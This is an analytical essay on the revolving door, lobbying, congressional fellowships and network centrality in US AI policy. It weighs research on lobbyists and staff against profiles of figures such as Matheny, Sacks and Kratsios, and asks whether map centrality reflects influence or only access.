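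Bertrand and colleagues found evidence that both contacts and expertise matter in lobbying. They took a lobbyist's campaign donations as a sign of contact with a politician, and a narrow range of issues as a sign of expertise. When a politician moved from a committee that handled health to one that handled defense, lobbyists who had donated to that politician became more likely to work on defense, which a health expert would have had little reason to do. But among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, specialists were more likely than generalists to belong to the other party, so politicians seem willing to hear from lobbyists of the other party who know the subject.

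Clients paid extra for both expertise and contacts, but more consistently for contacts. Lobbyists earned more when their own party was in power. Specialists did not earn more when their issue got more attention in Congress, mainly because generalists started lobbying on it too. This may be the most useful finding for AI policy, where the number of self-described experts has grown quickly. However, donations are only indirect evidence of contact, since a lobbyist can know a senator well without giving money.

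Contacts among aides matter too. McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections* counted each new lobbyist's former office colleagues who still worked in Congress. An increase from 70 to 128 colleagues predicted $155,000 more revenue in the first year, controlling for job title and chamber. The published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), concludes that these ties are the main reason such lobbyists are worth more. Like the network of Senate offices that shared a fellowship program, the count is a projection. It assumes that people who worked in the same office knew each other, which is fair for a House office of twenty people. But an aide with many former colleagues may also have served longer and learned more, so this design separates contacts from expertise less cleanly than a senator's departure does.

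Shepherd and You (2019), in *Exit Strategy*, studied how congressional staffers behave before they leave to become lobbyists. They identified 4,520 such staffers in payroll records from 2001 to 2014. House members who employed more of these future lobbyists sponsored more bills and got more bills through Congress. The extra bills tended to concern health, the environment and commerce, on which many lobbying clients want help. There was no such pattern in the Senate.

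Shepherd and You report that a one-standard-deviation increase in staff who later become lobbyists is associated with a 20 percent rise in a member's score for legislative effectiveness. But their regression uses the logarithm of the score, and its coefficient of 0.0317 implies a rise of about 3 percent for each future lobbyist, or about 1 percent for one standard deviation. The journal lists a correction to the article, which is worth checking before quoting the 20 percent figure. Their main illustration is Representative John Carter of Texas, whose score fell from 2.23 to 0.17 after two such aides left. At 3 percent each, their departures would explain very little of that fall.

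Their test of motive is more convincing. If aides work harder to impress lobbying firms, the effect should be strongest just before they leave, and should disappear when they could not have planned their departure. Shepherd and You found that House offices were more productive in the last term of aides who could choose when to leave. They found no increase when the member had died, lost an election, resigned in a scandal or run for another office. One objection is that a member fighting a scandal or a losing campaign probably legislates less anyway, however hard the staff work.

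The same researchers used disclosures of lobbying for foreign clients from 2007 to 2010 to track who met whom. Offices with more aides who later became lobbyists held more meetings with lobbying firms, mostly with staff rather than the member. An aide who meets a firm often may be helping the office, looking for a job, or both at once.

### When the lobbyist goes into government

Fellows mostly move in the opposite direction, from outside organizations into government. Egerod and McCrain (2023), in *Lobbyists into Government*, found 815 lobbyists who made that move between 2001 and 2020, 610 to congressional staff and 205 to agencies. Compared with similar firms, the firms they left saw revenue rise by about 36 percent, or $320,000 a year. The gain was roughly twice as large when the lobbyist went to Congress as when they went to an agency.

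When a lobbyist left to work in the Senate, the firm's existing clients paid it more, apparently for a connection it could now offer as a premium service. The firm did not attract new clients. More than 35 percent of these lobbyists later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of those returned to their old firm.

### What carries over to fellows

None of these estimates applies directly to outside-funded fellows. Shepherd and You started from the congressional payroll, which omits fellows, and then dropped interns and temporary staff. Think tanks also don't have clients whose payments could be used to estimate the value of a former fellow's contacts. The grants a think tank receives might rise after an employee enters the Senate, but a funder that already pays for both the think tank and the fellowship has no need to buy access from either.

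The findings on contacts probably apply to fellows too, but more weakly, because a fellow who spends a year in one office meets fewer future contacts than a career aide. The average senator's personal office had 52 staff over a two-year Congress, so a fellow there would leave with fewer ties than the 70 at the start of McCrain's example, though other fellows in the same cohort add some. These ties also lose value when the contacts leave, as they did for the lobbyists. If think tanks hire former fellows for their contacts, they should prefer those whose host senator is still in office and sits on a committee that handles AI, whereas the senator's current position should not matter if they hire for expertise. Horizon's figure of over 90 percent of alumni in policy or government jobs cannot show which reason applies, because it does not give each fellow's host and next employer.

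Hope of a future job may affect fellows more than aides. An aide can stay for years without thinking about the next post, but a fellow knows the end date from the first day and so is always in the position of Shepherd and You's last-term staff. Whom fellows try to impress depends on whether they hope to stay with the host office or join a think tank or an AI company. The research on aides suggests that fellows who want an outside job will work harder on the issues that potential employers follow and meet those employers more often. There is less reason to expect outright favors, which are hard for one staffer to deliver in a Congress that decides by majority vote.

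Fellows placed in government most closely resemble lobbyists who enter government. A lobbyist who takes a Senate job leaves the firm's payroll, while a fellowship program keeps paying its fellow throughout the placement, so the fellow's tie is stronger in that respect. Unlike a lobbying firm, though, Horizon has no clients it could charge for the connection.

### Four careers and two exits

Several people on reporters' maps of AI policy have moved between government and outside employers. The last column of this table gives the latest date confirmed for each post in the record used here, and some people may have moved since.

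| Person | Posts, in order | Moves | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | US intelligence research agency; CSET; White House, 2021–2022; RAND | Exit, return, exit | RAND, October 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, among others; US AI Safety Institute | Entry | The institute, 2024 |
| Michael Kratsios | White House, 2017–2021; Scale AI; White House science office | Entry, exit, return | The science office, July 2026 |
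| David Sacks | Craft Ventures; White House AI and crypto czar, until March 2026; president's science council | Entry | The council, July 2026 |
| A top aide to Senator Schumer | US Senate; Microsoft | Exit | Microsoft, 2023 |
| Cédric O | French government; Mistral | Exit | Mistral, 2023 |

Matheny's career shows why it matters where the record starts. He had run a government agency before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET in January 2019, and he returned to government two years later, at the White House. A map that begins with the grant would leave out his earlier service and could make the grant look like the reason he got the White House job. His earlier service is a simpler explanation. Open Philanthropy may have chosen him partly because he was the kind of person governments hire. The grant may still have helped, since it gave him an institute of colleagues, including Buchanan.

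His seat on Anthropic's trust came after his White House job but overlapped with his work at RAND, whose staff were then helping with Biden's executive order on AI. The worry about that period is therefore that he had a role at an AI company while he was president of a think tank, not while he was a White House official.

Christiano's appointment to an institute that tests AI systems has several conflicting explanations, and no single entry in his job history is enough to establish which is right. In 2024 Senator Cruz cited his time at OpenAI as a sign that technology companies were shaping policy from the inside. AI Watch, the public roster of people in AI safety, also lists him at Open Philanthropy, so another critic could describe the same appointment as a success for effective altruists. He was also an obvious hire because he had spent years researching how to make AI systems safe.

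The two exits come from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on industry influence in early 2024. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first closed forum on AI. The aide's move may have helped, but Microsoft was a leading AI company and would have been invited to almost any such forum, so the move could explain at most its second seat.

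Cédric O had been France's minister for digital affairs and had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. After he joined Mistral, a French AI company, he lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His is one of the few cases in which an official's known views can be compared with his later lobbying, though a critic of big American companies might support a small French one without changing his mind. Wei and colleagues describe him as a co-founder of Mistral, but Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), call him a shareholder and adviser. Founding a company is a much closer tie than advising one, so anyone mapping the network should record both descriptions until a company document confirms his role.

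### Sacks, Kratsios and the tracker

In July 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, began publishing profiles of people who shape the second Trump administration's AI policy. Its *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) covers Sacks, Kratsios, Elon Musk, Oracle chairman Larry Ellison, investor Marc Andreessen, and Sam Altman and Chris Lehane of OpenAI.

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm with holdings in AI, defense and crypto companies. He entered the White House as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work for the government no more than 130 days a year. According to the tracker's introduction, he stayed "well over 130 days after his appointment", but the limit counts only days worked, so this does not show that he broke it. He resigned in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology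 (PCAST). Of PCAST's 13 members, 12 are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

The more serious charge against Sacks concerns his investments. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that in May 2025 he negotiated a deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, including Nvidia, while he was invested in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. It does not give the size of his holding, which matters a good deal. Even so, this conflict of interest is more direct than the one Politico found in 2023, because Sacks negotiated the deal himself, whereas Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic could affect a Senate office only through a foundation, a fellowship program and a supervisor.

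The case that Kratsios's last employer, Scale AI, shaped his policies is weaker. He had been chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm before he entered government, and he helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for lighter regulation and faster construction of data centers. But he told senators that September that the plan built on an AI initiative from 2018, when he was already working in the White House. If his views have changed little since then, they can hardly have come from Scale AI. The company may have hired him because of those views, or because he was likely to return to government if Trump did.

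The tracker also includes two episodes that have little to do with job titles. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, helping Trump choose staff, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. Andreessen was advising the person who made the appointments, whereas a donor who pays for fellows has to wait for an office to accept them.

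In May 2026, two months after Sacks left his post as AI czar, he, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump to drop an executive order that would have regulated the most advanced models. Trump later issued a softer version. If the report is right, it is better evidence of influence than any career on the list, because it identifies what the three men asked for and how Trump's decision changed. It also suggests that Sacks's access depended more on knowing the president than on holding the job, as one would expect from the research on lobbyists.

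The Revolving Door Project describes its subjects as the people behind some of the administration's least popular decisions. This is a reasonable basis for choosing whom to criticize, but it measures the revolving door poorly. The project includes Altman, who had never held a government post, and Lehane, whose best-known political work was for Bill Clinton in the 1990s. It would leave out an official who came from an AI company and then regulated it strictly.

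### Lobbyists and staff trips

Most of the other ways companies reach policymakers, including lobbying, don't require anyone to change jobs. Lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). These totals are rough because a lobbying report gives one amount for all the issues it lists. They also combine spending by companies that disagree. For example, the industry total includes Anthropic's spending, although in 2025 Anthropic urged the administration to keep the chip export controls that Sacks worked to loosen.

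The companies' $130 million is not directly comparable with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety and related work in the same year, so the two figures don't establish that the safety side is richer. Much of Coefficient's money pays for laboratory research, and the companies' figure leaves out their think tank grants, advertising and election spending. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million on a single primary in New York, where it helped to defeat Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law.

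Many of the people who run these campaigns have moved between political jobs. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* found that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had worked for Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and that the other, Zac Moffatt, had co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Several former Targeted Victory executives now work on related campaigns, and one lobbies on AI for Andreessen's firm. The moves from Targeted Victory to these campaigns were between private employers, so a study of the revolving door would not count them.

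Companies also pay for congressional aides to travel. In May 2026 a nonprofit arm of the industry's trade association took a dozen aides to Austin for three days to visit technology companies and meet executives of firms such as Nvidia, Dell and Google. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of Representatives Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee. Four days after the aides returned, two House members published a draft bill that would bar states from adopting new AI rules for three years, as the trade association wanted. The bill would also require large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year.

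Despite the timing, the trip is unlikely to have shaped much of the draft, which was 269 pages long and must have been mostly written before anyone flew to Austin. The trip could more easily have affected the advice the same aides later gave their members on amendments and votes. To find out, a researcher would have to compare those offices' positions before and after the trip with the positions of similar offices that sent nobody.

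An earlier series of trips took House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit set up in December 2024 by a fundraising firm for Senate Democrats, sponsored them. Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, found that 12 of the nonprofit's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, including at least six for AI companies. Moore could trace the trips because aides must disclose travel that an outside group pays for. The House does not keep a comparable record of fellows, so a year-long fellowship there can be harder to trace than a three-day visit to a technology company.

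### What the experts expected in 2024

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, when Congress was still discussing a broad AI law. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning industry's power to decide which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, meaning bent the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. They worried more about weak rules than about licensing rules that would protect the big companies. The main charge against the safety groups a few months earlier had been about such licensing rules.

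The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Two said it was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to grow once AI rules existed, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them. One thought it might eventually become as large as the defense industry's. Since then, Congress has not passed a broad AI law, and the most visible moves have been from industry into government, with investors and executives joining an administration that opposes most regulation.

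One former congressional aide said that extra technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. If that is right, a company could gain from paying for a fellow who never does it a favor, and a safety funder could lose by paying for one. The study's lead author, Kevin Wei, was a technology policy fellow at RAND, one of Open Philanthropy's main grantees. That is no reason to doubt the interviews, but they covered only influence by industry, so the study did not examine any influence from the funders of think tanks.

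### Counting both sides by one rule

Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles for signs that AI companies had captured policy and recorded ten instances of the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

The rate depended heavily on how the articles were found. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 5 percent of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people coded each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 cases they did not agree on any form of capture until they had discussed it. The study counted news reports, so officials who attracted no coverage would not appear, and it did not look for people who had come from safety groups.

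The Bull Moose Project and the Washington Examiner, by contrast, looked mainly for people with ties to effective altruism. Lobbying disclosures apply one rule to both sides, but most think tank staff never have to register, so a count based on disclosures would include a Senate aide who joins OpenAI as a lobbyist but not one who joins RAND.

None of these sources uses the same rule to count people from safety groups and people from AI companies, so they cannot show which side has sent more people into government or which hires more officials afterward. They also cannot show whether either rate is unusual, because they leave out officials who came from universities or the military and went back there. The lists of names cannot test whether effective altruists had special access under Biden or whether venture capitalists have it under Trump, though both may be true, because critics chose the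 names to illustrate those claims.

A fairer count would start from government posts instead of people. A researcher could list every job since 2021 with substantial responsibility for AI in the White House, the AI Safety Institute and the main congressional committees, then record where each holder worked immediately before and after. This would treat Matheny and Kratsios the same way as a career civil servant whom no journalist has mentioned. The list would also have to include outside-funded fellows, who would need to be found through sources other than payroll records. Leaving them out would miss one of the safety funders' main routes into Congress, as well as the fellows whom AI companies helped fund.

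## Checking whether centrality measures influence or access

A complete list of AI posts, with the jobs their holders had before and after, would show who had been in a position to affect policy, but not whether the best-connected people had changed any of it. Using centrality scores to measure influence raises a problem of validity, which is whether the scores measure what people take them to measure. There are no known values of influence to check the scores against, so researchers have compared them with things that are easier to observe. Most have used either access or influence reputation, which is how influential other participants say an actor is.

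### Atlanta and New Haven

Scholars were arguing about this long before anyone computed a betweenness score. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter tried to learn who ran Atlanta. He gathered lists of prominent people in business, government, civic groups and high society, and asked a panel of well-informed residents to pick the leaders. He then interviewed many of those chosen, partly about one another. Hunter concluded that a small circle, mostly businessmen, made the city's major decisions and left officials to carry them out.

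Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, objected that Hunter had only found out whom people thought powerful. In 1958 he argued that anyone who believes in a ruling elite should show that it is a well-defined group, that it disagreed with other likely groups on a fair sample of important decisions, and that it regularly got its way. The disagreement matters most, because a group that always supports what was going to happen anyway will get its way every time without having any influence.

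Dahl also noticed that people could easily avoid the test. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, people can suppose that a hidden group behind them does, and if that group does not rule either, that another group behind it does. The Bull Moose Project took a step in this direction in 2026, when it interpreted the safety movement's Republican lobbyists as "cover" for a Democratic operation.

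For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and recorded who got a proposal adopted or blocked someone else's. Apart from the mayor, people who succeeded in one area seldom did so in another. Hunter's panel could not have discovered this, because it gave each leader one reputation for the whole city. A single centrality score for all of AI policy has the same defect, since RAND might have a lot of influence on chip controls and hardly any on rules for facial recognition.

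AI policy offers few decisions that meet Dahl's conditions. The licensing proposals of 2023 come closest. People in the safety network wanted licensing, IBM and Meta led a campaign against rules of that kind, and no licensing law passed. But one defeat is not a fair sample, and the safety groups shared it with OpenAI, which had also wanted licensing. The chip controls on China are a poorer test because many national security hawks also wanted them and could claim the same victory.

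In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl's method was flawed too, because counting who wins decisions misses the power to keep a question from ever reaching a decision. People can use a community's values and procedures to confine politics to "safe" issues, so that someone with a grievance expects to fail and keeps quiet. Stone (2006) noted that the article did not defend Hunter's method. Bachrach and Baratz wanted a wider view of power than either Hunter or Dahl had taken.

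The complaint that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms partly resembles Bachrach and Baratz's argument. They wrote about people who suppress an issue because it threatens them, but safety funders have no obvious reason to fear a law on biased facial recognition. If the complaint is right, the funders' grantees are using up Congress's attention, perhaps without meaning to. AI companies have a more direct interest in keeping such laws off the agenda. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mentioned agenda-setting by industry more often than any other kind of influence.

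Either version is hard to test, because a question that nobody raises leaves no recorded vote or network tie. A researcher could look for people who tried to raise one, such as an aide whose bill on biased hiring software found no sponsor, or a witness invited by a committee and then dropped. Without such cases, any silence could count as evidence, and Dahl's complaint about hidden elites would apply again. Bachrach and Baratz were still defending the idea against a critic, Geoffrey Debnam, in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975).

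### What centrality predicts

Researchers who study policy networks have mostly asked Hunter's question again, of many more people. *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2021) used surveys of organizations involved in climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and Sweden between 2012 and 2016. Of 558 ministries, parties, companies, research institutes and campaign groups, 401 answered. Each received a list of the others in its country and marked those it considered "especially influential in domestic climate change politics". The organizations also named their collaborators and reported how often they used tactics such as lobbying, petitions and press releases.

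Wagner and colleagues analyzed the answers with an exponential random graph model, which works somewhat like a regression in which each case is a possible tie, here "A names B as influential". The model accounts for the tendency of nominations to cluster and for some organizations naming nearly everyone, whereas an ordinary regression would treat each answer as independent of the rest.

In all six countries, organizations were more likely to nominate their own collaborators as influential. With other factors held constant, collaboration doubled the odds of a nomination in Czechia and raised them nearly sixfold in Sweden. Higher betweenness in the collaboration network also raised an organization's odds. The researchers scaled each country's betweenness scores to add up to 100, and each extra point raised the odds by between 11 percent (Portugal) and 19 percent (Czechia). Government departments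 had higher odds of a nomination in every country, from less than double in Portugal to about eleven times in Sweden.

Tactics were less consistently related to reputation. Frequent lobbying was associated with a stronger reputation in three countries. Media work was associated with a stronger reputation in three and a weaker one in two. Wagner and colleagues concluded that ties and official roles predict reputation better than tactics do, which gives established groups an advantage over newcomers.

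The finding is the best support in this literature for taking centrality seriously, but it concerns working relationships that the organizations reported themselves. Most maps of AI safety record grants, placements and former jobs, and a grant can connect two organizations whose staff rarely speak. The study therefore gives some support to a claim about RAND or CSET based on whom their experts work with, but very little to a claim about Open Philanthropy based on how many grants it made.

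Earlier studies had similar results. Karin Ingold and Philip Leifeld examined five national and local policy networks, expecting reputation to depend on both formal authority and network position. According to Wagner and colleagues' summary, actors had stronger reputations if they sat on more policy committees, collaborated with more partners or had higher betweenness. A committee seat provides both a formal role and contacts, so it is hard to separate the effect of authority from that of position.

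Michael Heaney interviewed 168 representatives of interest groups in American health policy and compared several kinds of tie. The representatives attributed more influence to groups they communicated with, groups in their own coalitions and groups that worked on the same issues. Heaney treated reputation as varying from one part of a network to another, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single ranking. For example, aides who have hosted Horizon fellows would probably rate Horizon's influence higher than chip lobbyists would, and neither group would be wrong.

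Other researchers have compared network position with access. Beyers and Braun (2014), in *Ties that count*, studied 107 Dutch interest groups and found that a group's chances of reaching policymakers depended on its place within its coalition and its relations outside it. But Fraussen and Beyers, in *The Usual Suspects?*, a study of Belgian health policy, observe that a diverse set of groups can get access to government, while people are unlikely to consider them all equally influential. To explain the difference, they again used reputation, this time drawing on interviews with experts and 45 health groups.

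*A Longitudinal Analysis of Interest Group Influence in Retirement Policy* (Scott, 2010) used public records instead of a survey and got a different result. Scott followed 392 organizations that lobbied in Washington on pensions and Social Security between 1998 and 2004. Two organizations were tied if their disclosure reports listed the same bills or issues. A separate network recorded which organizations belonged to an association or had hired a lobbying firm. Scott then counted how often each organization testified before the four congressional committees that handled retirement policy, a total of 119 appearances at 64 hearings.

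None of the network measures, including betweenness in both networks, predicted testimony, but coalition membership did. Each additional coalition an organization belonged to was associated with about 29 percent more appearances. Organizations that had been in the field for six years or more testified about five times as often as the rest, but most of that advantage vanished once Scott took coalitions into account. These organizations apparently got their invitations partly through the coalitions they had joined. Coalition membership was also associated with more newspaper coverage, and centrality in the membership network was associated with slightly more.

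Scott's result for centrality may arise because the network links organizations that lobby on the same pension bill, and these may be allies, opponents or strangers. Betweenness in that network is therefore poor evidence of who talks to whom. Linking AI groups that commented on the same bill would create the same problem, whereas coalition membership requires a decision to work together.

A group's record across several coalitions may matter more than its work in any one of them. Washington Monthly's *How interest groups really gain influence* (2013) describes a study by Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz of 115 groups involved in the 2003 law that added prescription drugs to Medicare. They argued that influence comes from a portfolio of coalition work on a range of issues, and that a group cannot build such a portfolio by choice alone, because it also depends on how other groups form alliances.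 Horizon takes no policy positions, so it cannot join a coalition in the ordinary way. If Scott, Heaney and Lorenz are right about how groups gain standing, Horizon's high score on a map of placements reflects a different kind of access, which it gets by supplying labor.

### Why a reputation can mislead

Participants in a policy network have seen things that no outsider has, and Hunter was right that their opinions are worth collecting. But they often judge influence by the same signs that someone mapping the network records. Suppose an aide keeps meeting people from one think tank at briefings and hears that three former colleagues have gone to work there. The aide may well conclude that the think tank is influential. Its reputation will then match its centrality, even if it has never changed a sentence in a bill.

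The tendency to name collaborators makes this worse. Wagner and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier research by Manuel Fischer and Pascal Sciarini. People may praise their partners to make themselves look important, or they may honestly overestimate the groups they see most. A third possibility is that organizations seek out influential partners, in which case the nominations are accurate. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does provide some evidence against simple favoritism, because organizations with similar views on climate policy were not more likely to name one another in any country. But Fischer and Sciarini had found that shared preferences raised an actor's reputation.

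Asking better judges would help if there were a reliable way to find them. *Being important or Knowing the Important* applied one method to a policy network of 225 nodes. The method separated people whom others agree are powerful from people who are good at identifying them, and only two or three middle managers belonged to both groups. This suggests that a survey of AI policy should include legislative directors and committee counsels as well as the heads of think tanks. But the method scores people as good judges if they name the same people as other good judges. If everyone in Washington overrated the same organization, respondents would score well for repeating that mistake.

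Groups can also gain a reputation by being associated with a success. Scott modeled how 190 organizations chose among 311 retirement bills in 1999 and 2000, and found that they favored bills that many others were already lobbying on and bills that went further in Congress. Scott thought they were choosing bills that were likely to succeed. But the measure records how far each bill eventually got, so the lobbying may have helped some of them advance. A group could gain a reputation for being on the winning side in either case. An AI group could do so with very little effort by endorsing an export control a week before the government announces it.

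Press coverage can raise a reputation too. Surveys of congressional aides before and after Politico's October 2023 article would almost certainly have shown that Horizon's reputation had risen, even though its fellows were still doing the same jobs.

However, reputation can create influence as well as reflect it. Scott argues that when participants believe an organization has influence, reporters quote it and coalitions ask it to lead, which brings it more attention. An aide who thinks that every other office listens to RAND has a reason to read RAND's memo. On this view, an inflated reputation may become accurate over time, so a survey that overstates an organization's past influence could still correctly predict its future influence.

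### Brokers, advisers and agents

The argument that central actors have influence starts with their access to information. Someone with ties to several congressional offices, an agency and two think tanks hears about a bill early, knows who objects to it and can offer a compromise. Ingold's research on Swiss climate policy, which Wagner and colleagues cite, found that such brokers were crucial in negotiations between opposing coalitions and influenced the policies chosen. This finding is closer to evidence of influence than any survey of reputations. An actor with many contacts can also set the agenda by circulating a plan before anyone else has one, as Jeff Alstott of RAND tried to do with licensing.

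Alstott's contacts account for how his plan reached so many offices, but not for what the offices did with it. Information also doesn't have to flow through the person with the highest centrality score, since congressional staff can call one another.

The main counterargument is that offices choose their advisers. Committee staff, as Scott describes them, want a witness who is credible and will behave as their boss would like, and previous research found that hearing testimony tends to go to lawmakers who already sympathize with it. If so, the agreement comes before the tie. A senator who is worried about AI will host an AI fellow, invite a safety researcher to testify and support a strict bill, and on the map the fellow and the researcher will look like the cause of that support. Funders do affect who is available for an office to choose, but that is very different from controlling what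 the office decides.

A related objection is that counting a fellow's access as the funder's assumes the fellow acts as the funder's agent. That would require the funder to know what the fellow is doing and have some way to reward or punish it. The hope of a later job at a funded think tank comes closest to such a reward, but it would affect some fellows much more than others.

Scott also suggests that an organization may have less freedom when its many partners are tied to each other, because it cannot say anything distinctive without upsetting one of them. Critics of the network seldom consider this possibility. Scott found weak evidence for it in newspaper coverage and none in hearing invitations. A large funder faces a similar problem when its grantees disagree, as people close to Open Philanthropy did about licensing. It can have ties to everyone in an argument and still be unable to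 make any one side win.

The change of president in January 2025 allows a rough comparison of these accounts. If the central position itself gives a group influence, the group should keep much of that influence under new officials who dislike its ideas, since it still has the contacts and the expertise. If officials mainly listen to people they already agree with, the group's influence over the executive branch should drop quickly even though its grants and fellows remain.

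### Policy reversals and a stable network

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI that includes reporting rules for the most powerful models |
| January 13, 2025 | The Commerce Department issues the AI diffusion rule, which would limit exports of advanced chips to most of the world |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order the same day |
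| May 13, 2025 | Two days before companies have to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department says it will rescind the rule and not enforce it |
| March 2026 | David Sacks leaves his post as White House AI czar |
| May 2026 | Trump drops an order that would have regulated the most advanced models, reportedly after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg object |
| Later in 2026 | Trump issues a softer version |

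Much of the safety network stayed in place throughout. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety and related work doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Horizon kept placing fellows, some with Republicans. The ties that broke were mostly in the White House, where Biden's appointees, including Ben Buchanan, lost their jobs and people such as Sacks came in. A map of grants and congressional fellows would therefore have looked almost the same in June 2025 as in December 2024, even though nearly all the White House staff had changed.

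The safety groups' centrality scores on the first map would have barely changed in the months when the groups lost the executive order and the chip rule, so those scores cannot have been measuring influence over presidential policy at the time. Either the groups had that influence in 2024 and lost it while remaining central, or they had little of it in 2024 despite being central.

We can't tell from the reversals whether RAND had influence or only access. Trump revoked the order because he had won an election on a platform that promised to, which is not evidence about who had shaped it. RAND's senior staff had helped write the order, and it was in force for almost fifteen months. If RAND's work changed what agencies did in that time, RAND had influence, even though the order was later revoked. But any such influence depended on a president who was willing to listen. Executive orders are also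 unusually easy to reverse. If Congress had passed the same requirements, a new president could not have removed them by signing an order.

The diffusion rule is a less clear case because it was only partly the safety network's policy. Officials wrote it mainly to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries, which many people outside the network also wanted. Nvidia had attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. On the map of Senate fellows from 2023, Nvidia is one of five companies that share a single tie to AAAS, yet it got the outcome it wanted and the much better-connected safety groups did not. That outcome alone doesn't show that Nvidia had influence, because the test of disagreement applies to Nvidia too, and others also had reasons to oppose the rule. Some foreign governments disliked it, and the new administration wanted to sell more American chips abroad. In the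 same month, the administration reached a preliminary deal under which the United Arab Emirates could buy up to 500,000 of them a year.

Trump did not repeal Biden's October 2022 controls on chip exports to China, although he later allowed Nvidia to sell China some chips that the government had blocked. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept testing models, with more emphasis on national security. A network map that treated it as one node would show a tie between safety researchers and the government lasting through both administrations, but not the change in what the government wanted from it.

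The policies that survived tended to have supporters who did not care much about rogue AI, such as people worried about China. That fits the view that officials listen to people they agree with. A defender of the safety network could answer that these policies survived because the network had spent years making its case to those supporters. Both explanations could be true, and a map of grants would look the same in either case.

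In 2026 the White House moved toward government review of the most advanced models, which safety groups had wanted for years. The network's main funders and programs had been in place while policy moved toward the safety groups' positions in 2023, away from them in 2025 and partly back in 2026, so their presence alone cannot explain the changes. By 2026, models had also become more capable, Sacks had left the White House staff, and some of Trump's own supporters had asked for such a review in the Humans First letter.

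How one interprets the letter can depend heavily on which grants the map includes. If old grants count, Humans First can be traced to Open Philanthropy, and the president's change of direction can be called a success for the safety network. With only current grants, the same change looks like conservative activists persuading a conservative president. To tell whether the letter mattered at all, one would need to know whether White House staff started drafting the order before or after the letter arrived.

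The dispute over that order comes closer to Dahl's test than the earlier episodes do, because the sides disagreed, at least some of their preferences were public, and Trump had to decide. If the reports are accurate, three wealthy men talked him out of the stronger order, and a map of grants and fellowships would not have linked Musk or Zuckerberg to the White House. Supporters of regulation still got a weaker version, which they might not have got a year earlier. One decision with a mixed result is not enough to rank the two sides, but it is better evidence of influence than the centrality scores of everyone involved.

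A funder's stable position on a map of grants may be misleading. *The roles actors play in policy networks* (Ingold, Fischer and Christopoulos, 2021) found that very few actors stay central over time. A funder stays at the center of a grant map for as long as it keeps paying, whatever officials think of it. If someone redrew the network every year from meetings with White House officials, the safety groups would probably become less central in early 2025 and investors such as Marc Andreessen more central. That map would measure access, but access to the president seems to have followed changes in policy much more closely than grants or fellowships did.

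## Testing whether a fellow changed what an office did

What one fellow changed in one office is an easier question than what a whole network changed in a president's policy. Answering it requires an estimate of the counterfactual, what the office would have done that year without the fellow. Researchers can base that estimate on, for example, a similar office that had no fellow. No published study appears to have done this for AI fellows. But political scientists and economists have studied ordinary congressional staff and short briefings for legislators, and their results suggest how large a fellow's effect might be and how hard it would be to detect.

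### Offices that already wanted an expert

Offices that hosted AI fellows will almost certainly have sponsored more AI bills than offices that did not, because an office that plans to work on AI has the most use for an AI fellow. This is the problem researchers call selection.

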